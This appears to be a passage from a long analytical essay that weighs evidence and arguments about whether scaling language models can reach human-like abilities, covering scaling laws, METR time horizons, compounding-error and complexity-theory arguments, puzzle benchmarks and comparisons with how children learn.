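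*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence. It uses results from about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score achievable with a given amount of pretraining computation. For 10²⁴ operations, the estimate was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard competition mathematics. On four of six tests, estimates fitted to earlier models also held for later ones. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring higher with the same amount of computation. Pretraining computation was thus still a good guide to most of these scores, and later training methods had raised the best achievable score mainly where answers are easy to check.

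### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

By then companies were also scaling reinforcement learning and test-time compute. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. When o1 attempted each problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, it reached 83%. OpenAI's charts showed accuracy rising roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of computation, both in training and at test time. Each doubling of computation added about the same number of percentage points, so returns diminished here too, though from a much higher starting accuracy.

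Reinforcement learning gets less feedback from its computation than pretraining does. Pretraining supplies a correction at every token, whereas a reasoning model may write 20,000 tokens and learn only that its final answer was wrong. The gains from reinforcement learning may also have a lower ceiling. In 2025 Devvrit Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on such training and found that success rates followed an S-shaped curve that levels off. Many choices in the training recipe only changed how fast a model approached its ceiling, but some raised the ceiling. If this holds for the largest models, companies that only add computation will eventually stop making gains, though improving the recipe as well may let them continue.

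Both ingredients already existed, but someone had to find out that the combination worked, and the curves for pretraining error did not predict it. That counts against the strong scaling hypothesis but not the weak one, whose defenders expect this kind of improvement. It also gives little support to the claim that a new paradigm is needed, since nobody had to give up transformers or pretraining.

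Part of the gain from reinforcement learning may be a one-off. It began as a small share of training costs, so companies could increase spending on it tenfold several times without raising their total spending much. Once it costs as much as pretraining, that spending can grow only as fast as the whole budget. Some forecasters therefore expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027.

### How long a task can a model complete?

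The most widely quoted evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled contractors attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR records how long the successful ones take. A model then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results, in effect

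probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time people need and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures difficulty, and says nothing about how long the model works, which is usually much less.

Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its horizon at 80% reliability was only 27 minutes. Those two figures imply a k of about 0.6, so the model should complete one in five tasks that are ten times as long as its 50% horizon.

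The first five figures below are from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last is from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which attributes it to The Information.

| Model | Released | Time horizon (50% success) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
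| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Faisal reports that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months. The slowdown some expected from reinforcement learning had not appeared.

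METR's estimates for individual models are uncertain. Its interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 with much longer tasks. The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in those times could still shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

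It is less clear how much improvement a doubling of the time horizon represents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was less impressive than it looks, but this doesn't explain away the recent growth, which has come in the harder range.

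The more serious objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer scores every task, none involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR concedes most of this. It also says that its horizons correspond to what a new hire could do without background knowledge, and that models do worse on messier work. The November update included some tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

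Records of real work show how large the difference can be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finished tasks from the company's own researchers without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this kind to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do, and that at 80% reliability the gap between forecasts and reality is widening.

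Naam is right about the level. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's four figures gives a horizon of just under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October, compared with the working week for Astra. But the horizon still doubled about every five months. Four figures are weak evidence of a trend, and OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. Even so, the messier measure shows fast growth from a much lower starting point, which would be unexpected if the models were improving only at benchmarks.

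### Falling returns and steady progress

Critics say that returns to scaling are diminishing, and defenders say that progress is as fast as ever. Both are right, because the critics measure gains per unit of computation and the defenders measure gains per year.

Returns per unit of computation fall steeply. The first hundredfold increase beyond Chinchilla reduces the error by 0.123, and the next reduces it by about 0.061 but takes a hundred times more computation. However, Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computation grows roughly tenfold a year, a figure they get by multiplying 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, then rounding down. At that rate, computation grows a hundredfold every two years, so the reducible error would halve every two years for as long as the growth lasts.

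Broader measures show no slowdown in yearly progress. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises a study METR conducted inside Anthropic. METR found that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous nineteen months, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no strong diminishing returns. However, outsiders can't check the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which matters most here, because Anthropic redacted it.

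By contrast, extra spending on a single problem can bring only small gains. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each further 1% of speed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run, and the best two gained about 1% and 1.5%. Several agents were never better value than people, and the others were better value only on budgets below about $3,300. This was a single contest, and the models were older than GPT-6 Astra, but the result suggests that more computation can't always make up for a missing idea.

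Diminishing returns don't by themselves imply a ceiling. In the Hoffmann formula, the reducible error never stops falling. The third premise is therefore easier to defend as a claim that scaling can't supply an ability in practice than as a claim that it never could. Suppose some ability appeared only once the reducible error was a sixteenth of Chinchilla's. Scaling could supply it in principle, but that would take four halvings of the error, or about 100 million times Chinchilla's computation, which nobody could afford.

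### Limits on text, money and electricity

The nearest limit to scaling is the supply of text. By one of their methods, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with one trillion parameters is best trained on 26.5 trillion tokens, which is roughly all the public text on the internet by LeCun's estimate. For ten trillion parameters, the figure is 292 trillion. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the usable stock at around 300 trillion tokens, far more than LeCun did, partly because it assumed good text could be used several times. Epoch expected companies to use up that stock between 2026 and 2032.

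Genewein and colleagues think that companies may get past this fairly smoothly by training models on data from the models' own attempts at tasks, in simulations and in the real world. This is already happening for mathematics and code. It is much less certain for tasks that can't be graded automatically, where METR found the models weakest.

In 2024 Epoch AI judged that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, some 10,000 times GPT-4's, would be feasible by 2030, and that power supply and chip production were the tightest constraints. By the Hoffmann formula, that increase in computation would cut the reducible error to about a quarter of its previous level.

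Money may be the first limit on scaling. Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a budget of $1 billion would grow to $9.5 trillion in ten years, about a third of the present American economy. If spending stopped growing, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would still multiply effective computation by 4.5 a year, and the reducible error would halve every three years instead of every two. If algorithms also stopped improving, halving the error would take more than eleven years. Algorithmic progress depends partly on spending, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments.

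## Arguments that the transformer itself is limited

Shortages of text, money and electricity limit scaling in practice. Some critics argue that scaling would fail even without those limits, because of how a transformer produces its answers or how neural networks learn. If an argument of this kind worked, it would directly support the third premise.

### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun's best-known argument is about autoregressive models, which produce one token at a time and base each on the tokens before it. His slides for a seminar at New York University, which PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes, called such models "doomed". Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable answers. If these errors are independent and nothing can undo them, an answer of n tokens is still reasonable with probability

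(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, that is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000, which is only a page or two of text.

The algebra is correct, but the assumptions are doubtful. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the formula also assumes that the error rate is constant and that the model can't repair its errors.

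The assumption that matters most in LeCun's argument is that later tokens never undo an error. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token but, once wrong, a 10% chance of getting back on course at each later token. In the long run it will be on course 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01) of the time, or about 91%, however long the answer is. A reasoning model can write a wrong step, check it and replace it, and only the final answer has to be right. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) restates LeCun's argument more formally but makes the same assumption.

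Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that tokens aren't equally risky. They cite evidence that only 5–10% of tokens, such as a factual claim or a "not", depend on distant context, and that the rest are easy to get right. If 9% of tokens are risky, a 1,000-token answer has 90 of them, and with a 1% error rate on each, the answer is correct 40% of the time. That is far better than the 0.004% expected if every token had that error rate, but the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length. To avoid exponential decline, the number of risky tokens must grow more slowly than the length of the answer, which Arbuzov and colleagues suggest but haven't measured.

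The most useful experiment here is in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). They gave models a list pairing five-letter words with whole numbers. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total, so the task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was getting fewer than half of its totals right.

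The error rate also rose as the task went on. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the earlier turns, models made more new mistakes, and larger models were no better. A model trained to continue text plausibly may add another error to a record full of them. So LeCun's formula was too optimistic in one way. But models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier total was wrong.

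Sinha and colleagues then asked how many words a model could handle in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. For GPT-5 this implies about one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps. They also turned LeCun's formula around. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, the task length at which it succeeds half the time is

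ln(0.5) / ln(p)

That is 69 steps for p = 99% and 693 for p = 99.9%. So even if errors are never repaired, the formula sets no fixed limit on length as long as scaling keeps lowering the error rate.

The formula also fits long agent runs badly. By METR's curve, Claude Opus 4.5 finishes about one in five tasks that are ten times as long as its 50% time horizon. With a constant rate of fatal errors, it would finish only 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The difference is large, though part of it may arise because METR's tasks vary in difficulty for reasons other than length.

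The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a more extreme case. It has 17 million lines, and if each had carried a one-in-a-million chance of an irreparable error, the proof would have had about a one-in-24-million chance of being correct. But proof-checking software rejects bad lines, and the model can try again. Most work has no such checker, and OpenAI's agents still failed at about two-thirds of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. *LEAD* (2026) finds that models last longer on puzzles when they split the task into parts and look a few steps ahead to catch mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long agent runs, concludes that success depends on the whole system, including how it recovers from failed actions. Compounding errors are therefore a serious engineering problem, but not a limit on transformers.

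### What a transformer can compute in one pass

In the same interview, LeCun complained that a language model uses the same amount of computation for every token, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, makes this complaint precise.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on all positions in parallel, so a longer input adds parallel work but no sequential steps. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers in one pass and computes with modest numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Each gate performs a simple operation, such as taking a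 majority vote of its inputs.

Some easy-sounding problems probably lie outside TC⁰. Given five cups in a row and a long list of instructions for rearranging them, a person can easily work out where each cup ends up by following the instructions one at a time. But according to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024), researchers widely conjecture that no TC⁰ circuit can find the final positions for lists of every length.

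Written reasoning removes the limit. The model can write down the order of the cups after each instruction, so each new token needs only one more small step. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the gain depends on how many steps the transformer can write. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer gains little. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result. P contains the problems an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

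With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) outlines the usual proof. The tokens the transformer writes record the machine's state, the symbols it writes and its movements along the tape. The transformer adds up these movements to find the machine's position on the tape.

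The one-pass theorem therefore limits models that answer immediately, but since 2024 companies have sold models that reason at length before answering. LeCun had expected systems that plan their answers to appear within a few years, but with a design "extremely different" from that of language models. OpenAI announced o1 six months after the interview, and it still wrote one token at a time. He also argued that searching through strings of tokens is very wasteful compared with adjusting an abstract representation of the answer, as his preferred designs do. He may be right, but that argument concerns efficiency rather than what transformers can do.

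The theorems describe what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights, but they don't show whether training would find that setting. When keeping running totals without written reasoning, even very large models couldn't handle more than six words in one turn. TC⁰ doesn't explain this failure, because a circuit can add up a list of numbers in parallel. The models had the capacity to do the task in one pass but hadn't learned to. The result about P also doesn't guarantee that a model will learn any particular procedure, or that the number of written steps will be practical.

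### Multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi

Other critics grant that a model can do each step of a task but doubt that it can combine the steps. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and almost none with five digits. When they gave GPT-3 extra training on multiplication, it did well on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations from their training data. Those models predate large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

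*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) credits Dziri and colleagues with a formal proof of LeCun's argument, but describes a failure that the argument doesn't explain well. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so 123 × 234 must end in 2 because 3 × 4 is 12. Yet models predicted the last digit better when the digits before it were correct. Similarly, planted errors led to new ones in the running totals.

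Apple researchers made the wider argument famous in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

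On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues thought the web probably has fewer examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles.

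In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply mostly written by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) found that Apple had marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three. Lawsen also argued that models were cutting long lists of moves short, and quoted one as stopping "to avoid making this too long". When he asked for a program that would print the solution to Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, several models usually wrote a correct one. He admitted he had run too few trials for firm statistics.

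In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. They replied that models still failed River Crossing with three pairs, and that in Tower of Hanoi with eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the models reached any limit on output length. They rejected the use of programs, comparing it to letting a student use software in an exam that tests integration by hand.

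Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues were right that output limits don't explain the early mistakes. But the sharp collapse is weaker evidence than it looks, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99.5% of its moves right would solve five disks 86% of the time, eight disks 28% and ten disks 0.6%, with no change in how it reasons. LeCun's formula fits this case quite well, because one illegal move in the final list makes the whole answer wrong.

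But a constant error rate doesn't explain everything. A rate high enough to cause a mistake around move 40 would also cause one in about half of all five-disk solutions, yet the model got nearly all of those right. Also, 11 moves are too few for small errors to add up. Something else got worse as the puzzles grew.

Writing the program is weaker evidence than Lawsen suggests, because many textbooks include programs for this puzzle. But the ban on programs is hard to justify in a test of whether human-like AI needs a new paradigm. AI agents already write and run code as part of their work, and few people could write out 32,767 moves without a mistake.

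Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* with nine puzzles and newer models, again without tools. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems at all six levels of difficulty, and Gemini 3 Pro was one of only two models to complete the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. But every model failed at the hardest water-jug puzzles, in which the player measures out an exact amount by pouring between two jugs, and doing well on one puzzle didn't predict doing well on another. Utsho and colleagues treat abrupt failure as a sign of shallow pattern-matching. That is doubtful, at least for the Tower of Hanoi, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The uneven results across puzzles are better evidence for their view.

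Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that models can now get much further before their performance collapses. This evidence is only indirect, because the benchmark's games don't require a thousand faultless moves in a row.

### A proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

The most ambitious argument applies to every method of learning from data, not just to transformers. In 2024 Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist in the Netherlands, and several colleagues published the Ingenia theorem. It is named after Dr Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who has perfect data and can use any learning method. According to the theorem, even she could not produce human-like behaviour in a feasible amount of time.

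*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), a published reply, sets out the problem she faces. She can draw samples that each pair a situation with something a person might do in it. She must use these to find a program, no longer than some limit, that behaves acceptably in new situations. The program only has to beat random choice by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as situations get more complex. If a tenth of all possible behaviours would be acceptable in some situation, for example, random choice succeeds 10% of the time, and the program has to beat 10% by that margin.

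The proof works by reduction. Van Rooij and colleagues show that anyone with a fast general method for Dr Ingenia's problem could also quickly solve Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, the task is roughly to decide whether some short program fits a set of data perfectly or no short program does better than guessing. Theorists had already shown that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so no fast general method for Dr Ingenia's problem can exist either.

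The proof's weak point is that it requires a method that works for any pattern in the data, including patterns built to be as hard as possible to find. Human behaviour is one particular source of data, and the theorem doesn't show that it is among the hard ones. Similarly, no one knows a fast method for solving Sudokus of every size, and most theorists think none exists, but people regularly solve the ones in newspapers.

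The reply adds that real learning systems have inductive biases, meaning that they tend to favour some kinds of pattern over others when several fit the data. A system can therefore do well on data that suit its biases and badly on other data. Repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has, and a demonstration that such behaviour is hard to learn for a system with particular biases.

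The argument would also rule out too much. It uses no special fact about people, so one could replace "what a person might do" with "the correct label for this photograph" or "an acceptable French translation" and conclude that machines can't learn those either, although they learned both years ago. Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly answer that photographs and translations are much simpler than the whole of human behaviour, but then the difficulty would come from facts about human behaviour that aren't in the proof.

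### "Only" function approximators

Some critics argue from the nature of neural networks, without measurements or theorems about where they fail. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) argues that neural networks can't produce general intelligence at any scale because they are "static function approximators" that can't reorganise their own structure. A function here is any rule that assigns an output to each input.

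The universal approximation theorem, which defenders of neural networks sometimes cite, is poor support for scaling, and Bui thinks it addresses the wrong level. According to its classic form, a network with a single layer of neurons between input and output can match any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as desired, if the layer is wide enough. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that a network of practical size will be enough.

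But calling something a function approximator doesn't show that it is limited. What a person does next is also a function if it depends on their present state and what they see and hear. Calling a transformer "static" adds little to the argument. A universal Turing machine's table of rules never changes, yet the machine can run any program if its tape is long enough, because what it has written affects what it does next. A transformer that reads its own reasoning works in a similar way.

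Bui also draws on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument, which Shojaee and colleagues also mention when explaining why they banned tools. Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook so well that their written replies pass for a native speaker's. He concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. The argument can't support the third premise if the missing ability concerns what a machine can do, because Searle stipulates that the replies are as good as a person's. It also applies to any program, including the ones LeCun and Gary Marcus would like to build, so it would count equally against a new paradigm in AI software.

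A more modest version of Bui's objection is that a network fitted to examples from one range may go badly wrong outside it, just as a curve fitted to a child's height between the ages of two and ten would greatly overestimate their height at forty. In the 2024 interview, LeCun said that training covers only a tiny part of what people might ask, and that a model patched for the common cases ends up as "a giant lookup table". But if the network has learned the rule that produced its examples, the rule may still hold outside their range, and researchers can test for that.

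## Arguments from how humans learn

People can learn a language, a trade or the layout of a new city from a modest amount of experience, so such learning is physically possible. Critics of scaling therefore often look for ability C in the way people learn. They point to how little data people need, how people keep learning throughout life, and how they learn from the consequences of their own actions. A model that lacks such an ability altogether is a much bigger problem for scaling than one that gets the same result with more data or computation.

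### A hundred million words

Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year and fewer than 100 million by age 13, according to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) puts the figure at about 350 million for an average person of college age. A typical large model trains on 20 trillion tokens by Yann LeCun's estimate, about 200,000 times as much as a 13-year-old has heard.

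Breadth explains part of this difference, since the model also learns Hungarian, contract law and several programming languages. A fairer comparison would train the model on about as many words as a child encounters. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest, does this by limiting entrants to 100 million words or fewer.

The winner of the first contest, in 2023, scored 0.74 on the combined tests, against 0.71 for Llama 2, a Meta model trained on 2 trillion tokens. In a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a nearly identical pair, the best entry scored only about 3% below people. These results are impressive, but Llama 2 would have scored slightly higher than the winner without one test, which measured whether models prefer grammatical rules to superficial patterns. The winner also went through its 100 million words more than 450 times, while no child hears every sentence that often.

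Later contests allowed about ten passes through the training data. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that new architectures and training objectives worked better than the more popular approach of putting the training material in a helpful order. They also found that 100 million words are too few for robust in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The attention patterns it depends on develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. So a model can get close to human performance on grammar with about as many words as a child encounters, but it has to read far more than a person does before it can reliably learn new tasks from examples.

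Language models' knowledge of the world also lags behind their grammar. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained small models on transcripts of what young children heard at home. One model picked the grammatical sentence 55% of the time when trained on an average family's data, and 67% of the time when trained on data from all 20 families. Its accuracy on everyday facts about objects and people stayed at 50%, which is chance. Children can learn many of those facts by looking and touching, so a transcript leaves out much of their evidence.

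Children also speed up. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used parents' reports on 1,841 children to estimate κ in

odds that a child says a given word ∝ (age)^κ

If every hour of listening counted equally, a child's odds of having learned a word would grow in proportion to age, and the exponent κ would be 1. Estimates of κ for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, so doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by at least 1,500 instead of 2. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times at the zoo. For small models trained on 24 million words of speech to children, the exponents were close to 1. However, children's brains mature during these years, which may explain some of why they learn words faster as they get older. Models this small also can't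 learn in context, which is how large models pick up new words.

### Replacing data with computation

Larger models need less data to reach the same prediction error, but under the Hoffmann scaling law this reduction has a limit. When a company divides its computation optimally between model size and data, the model-size and data terms of the reducible error are about equal. An infinitely large model would have no model-size term, so its data term could double without raising the total. With the corrected exponent of 0.37, it would need 2^(1/0.37), or about 6.5, times less data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates the reduction at about tenfold. He concludes that scaling can't make up the difference between models and people, who are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

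Patel's conclusion assumes that companies keep the same training recipe. Simple repetition doesn't change much. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that up to four passes over a text are nearly as good as new text, after which the gains fade quickly. Stronger regularization, which discourages memorising, and ensembles, which combine the predictions of separately trained models, help more. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates that with unlimited computation, a recipe using both would need 5.17 times less data than the baseline. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that an ensemble trained on 100 million tokens matched a standard model given 1 billion.

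These are ordinary techniques, and companies had little reason to develop them while new text was easy to get. But a tenfold reduction is small compared with a 200,000-fold difference, even if much of that difference reflects the model's wider knowledge.

### Twenty hours behind the wheel

Patel estimates that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. A writer for Transformer had to log 50 supervised hours in Florida, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Their road miles alone are over 100,000 times the writer's 1,500.

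The teenager has also spent 16 years, roughly 90,000 waking hours, watching things move. Waymo's real miles took about 8 million hours, assuming an average of 25 miles an hour, so counting childhood reduces the ratio to around 90. Patel still puts the gap at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. That is about right for Tesla, whose customers have driven 10 billion miles with its software. But both companies' totals include miles driven after their cars could already drive fairly well, so they overstate how much practice the software needed.

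A post on the forum LessWrong, *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, argues that most such comparisons set an experienced person against a network that starts from nothing. It cites a 2018 experiment in which Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised a simple video game, for example by replacing keys, ladders and monsters with plain blocks. People finished the original in under two minutes but needed over twenty without any of the main visual clues. Removing those clues hardly affected a learning program, which had never relied on them. People's speed in the original game therefore came largely from what they already knew.

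The post also points out that the driving software has to fit in a car. Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for perhaps 32 billion parameters, while the brain has some 150 trillion synapses (connections between neurons). Nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is worth, but by the Hoffmann formula, the best choice under that constraint would be a small model trained on a great deal of data.

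Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that no existing general-purpose learning program could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He argued that if one existed, somebody would have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. The post's author thought it about 60% likely that a much larger version of an existing method could drive as well as a person after roughly two years of varied driving, but agreed that a few algorithmic ideas were still missing. Byrnes's argument is stronger, because his comparison also allows the machine years of learning before it starts to drive. But nobody seems to have tried the experiment at anything near the scale of a human brain, so the obstacle could still be cost.

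### The four-year-old's eyes

LeCun compares a child with a language model by counting bytes instead of words. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about 115 terabytes through the eyes, while the model has been trained on some 100 terabytes of text. The arithmetic is sound, given some generous rounding, since the text comes to only 60 to 90 terabytes at the three bytes per token that IT之家 reports. His figure of 2 megabytes a second for the optic nerve is also plausible, since measurements on guinea pigs suggest about 1.25 megabytes a second for a human retina. In 2024 LeCun assumed a rate ten times higher, which gave the child over a petabyte.

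But raw bytes are a poor measure of what someone can learn. A child who looks at a blank wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes by this count, as much as the text of about 20,000 novels. LeCun has argued that the redundancy of video is an advantage, because a learner can find patterns only in data that is partly predictable. If he is right, how much a child can learn from video depends on its structure rather than its size in bytes.

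The intelligence of people blind from birth is a more serious problem for the argument. Byrnes estimates that vision supplies over 99% of the data reaching the brain. By that estimate, a blind child would have received about one terabyte by the age of four instead of 115, yet blind people are as intelligent as anyone else. LeCun could answer that blind children still touch things, drop them and bump into them, and so learn directly about the physical world. This is a good answer, but it implies that action is what matters, and a calculation about the optic nerve doesn't measure action.

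Today's leading models also train on images, but at small scales this hasn't yet made models better at learning language. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that no entry in BabyLM's image-and-text category beat the organisers' baseline models. Few teams entered, and Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the category's design was partly to blame.

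### Evolution as pretraining

Defenders of scaling often reply that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, so a newborn already has the benefit of hundreds of millions of years of data. But the size of the human genome limits how much evolution could pass on this way. The genome has about 3 billion letters, and each holds two bits because there are four possible letters. The total is 750 megabytes, or about one bit for every 25,000 synapses in the brain, so the genome can't contain anything like a trained model's weights.

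The genome could easily contain a design for the network, a learning rule and a set of innate drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity. Patel thinks evolution found something of this kind, and that the equivalent of training a model's parameters happens during a person's life. If so, the reply about evolution supports much of the critics' case, because people learn efficiently thanks to inductive biases that transformers may lack. But whatever is missing would be compact, and AI researchers might find it without a revolution.

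Training can also supply some useful biases. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment in which researchers first trained a model on 160 million tokens of artificial grid patterns, each generated by a hidden rule. The model then learned from ordinary text, mathematics or code about 1.5 times faster. This preparation worked better than 1.6 billion tokens of web text, although the patterns contained no facts about the world.

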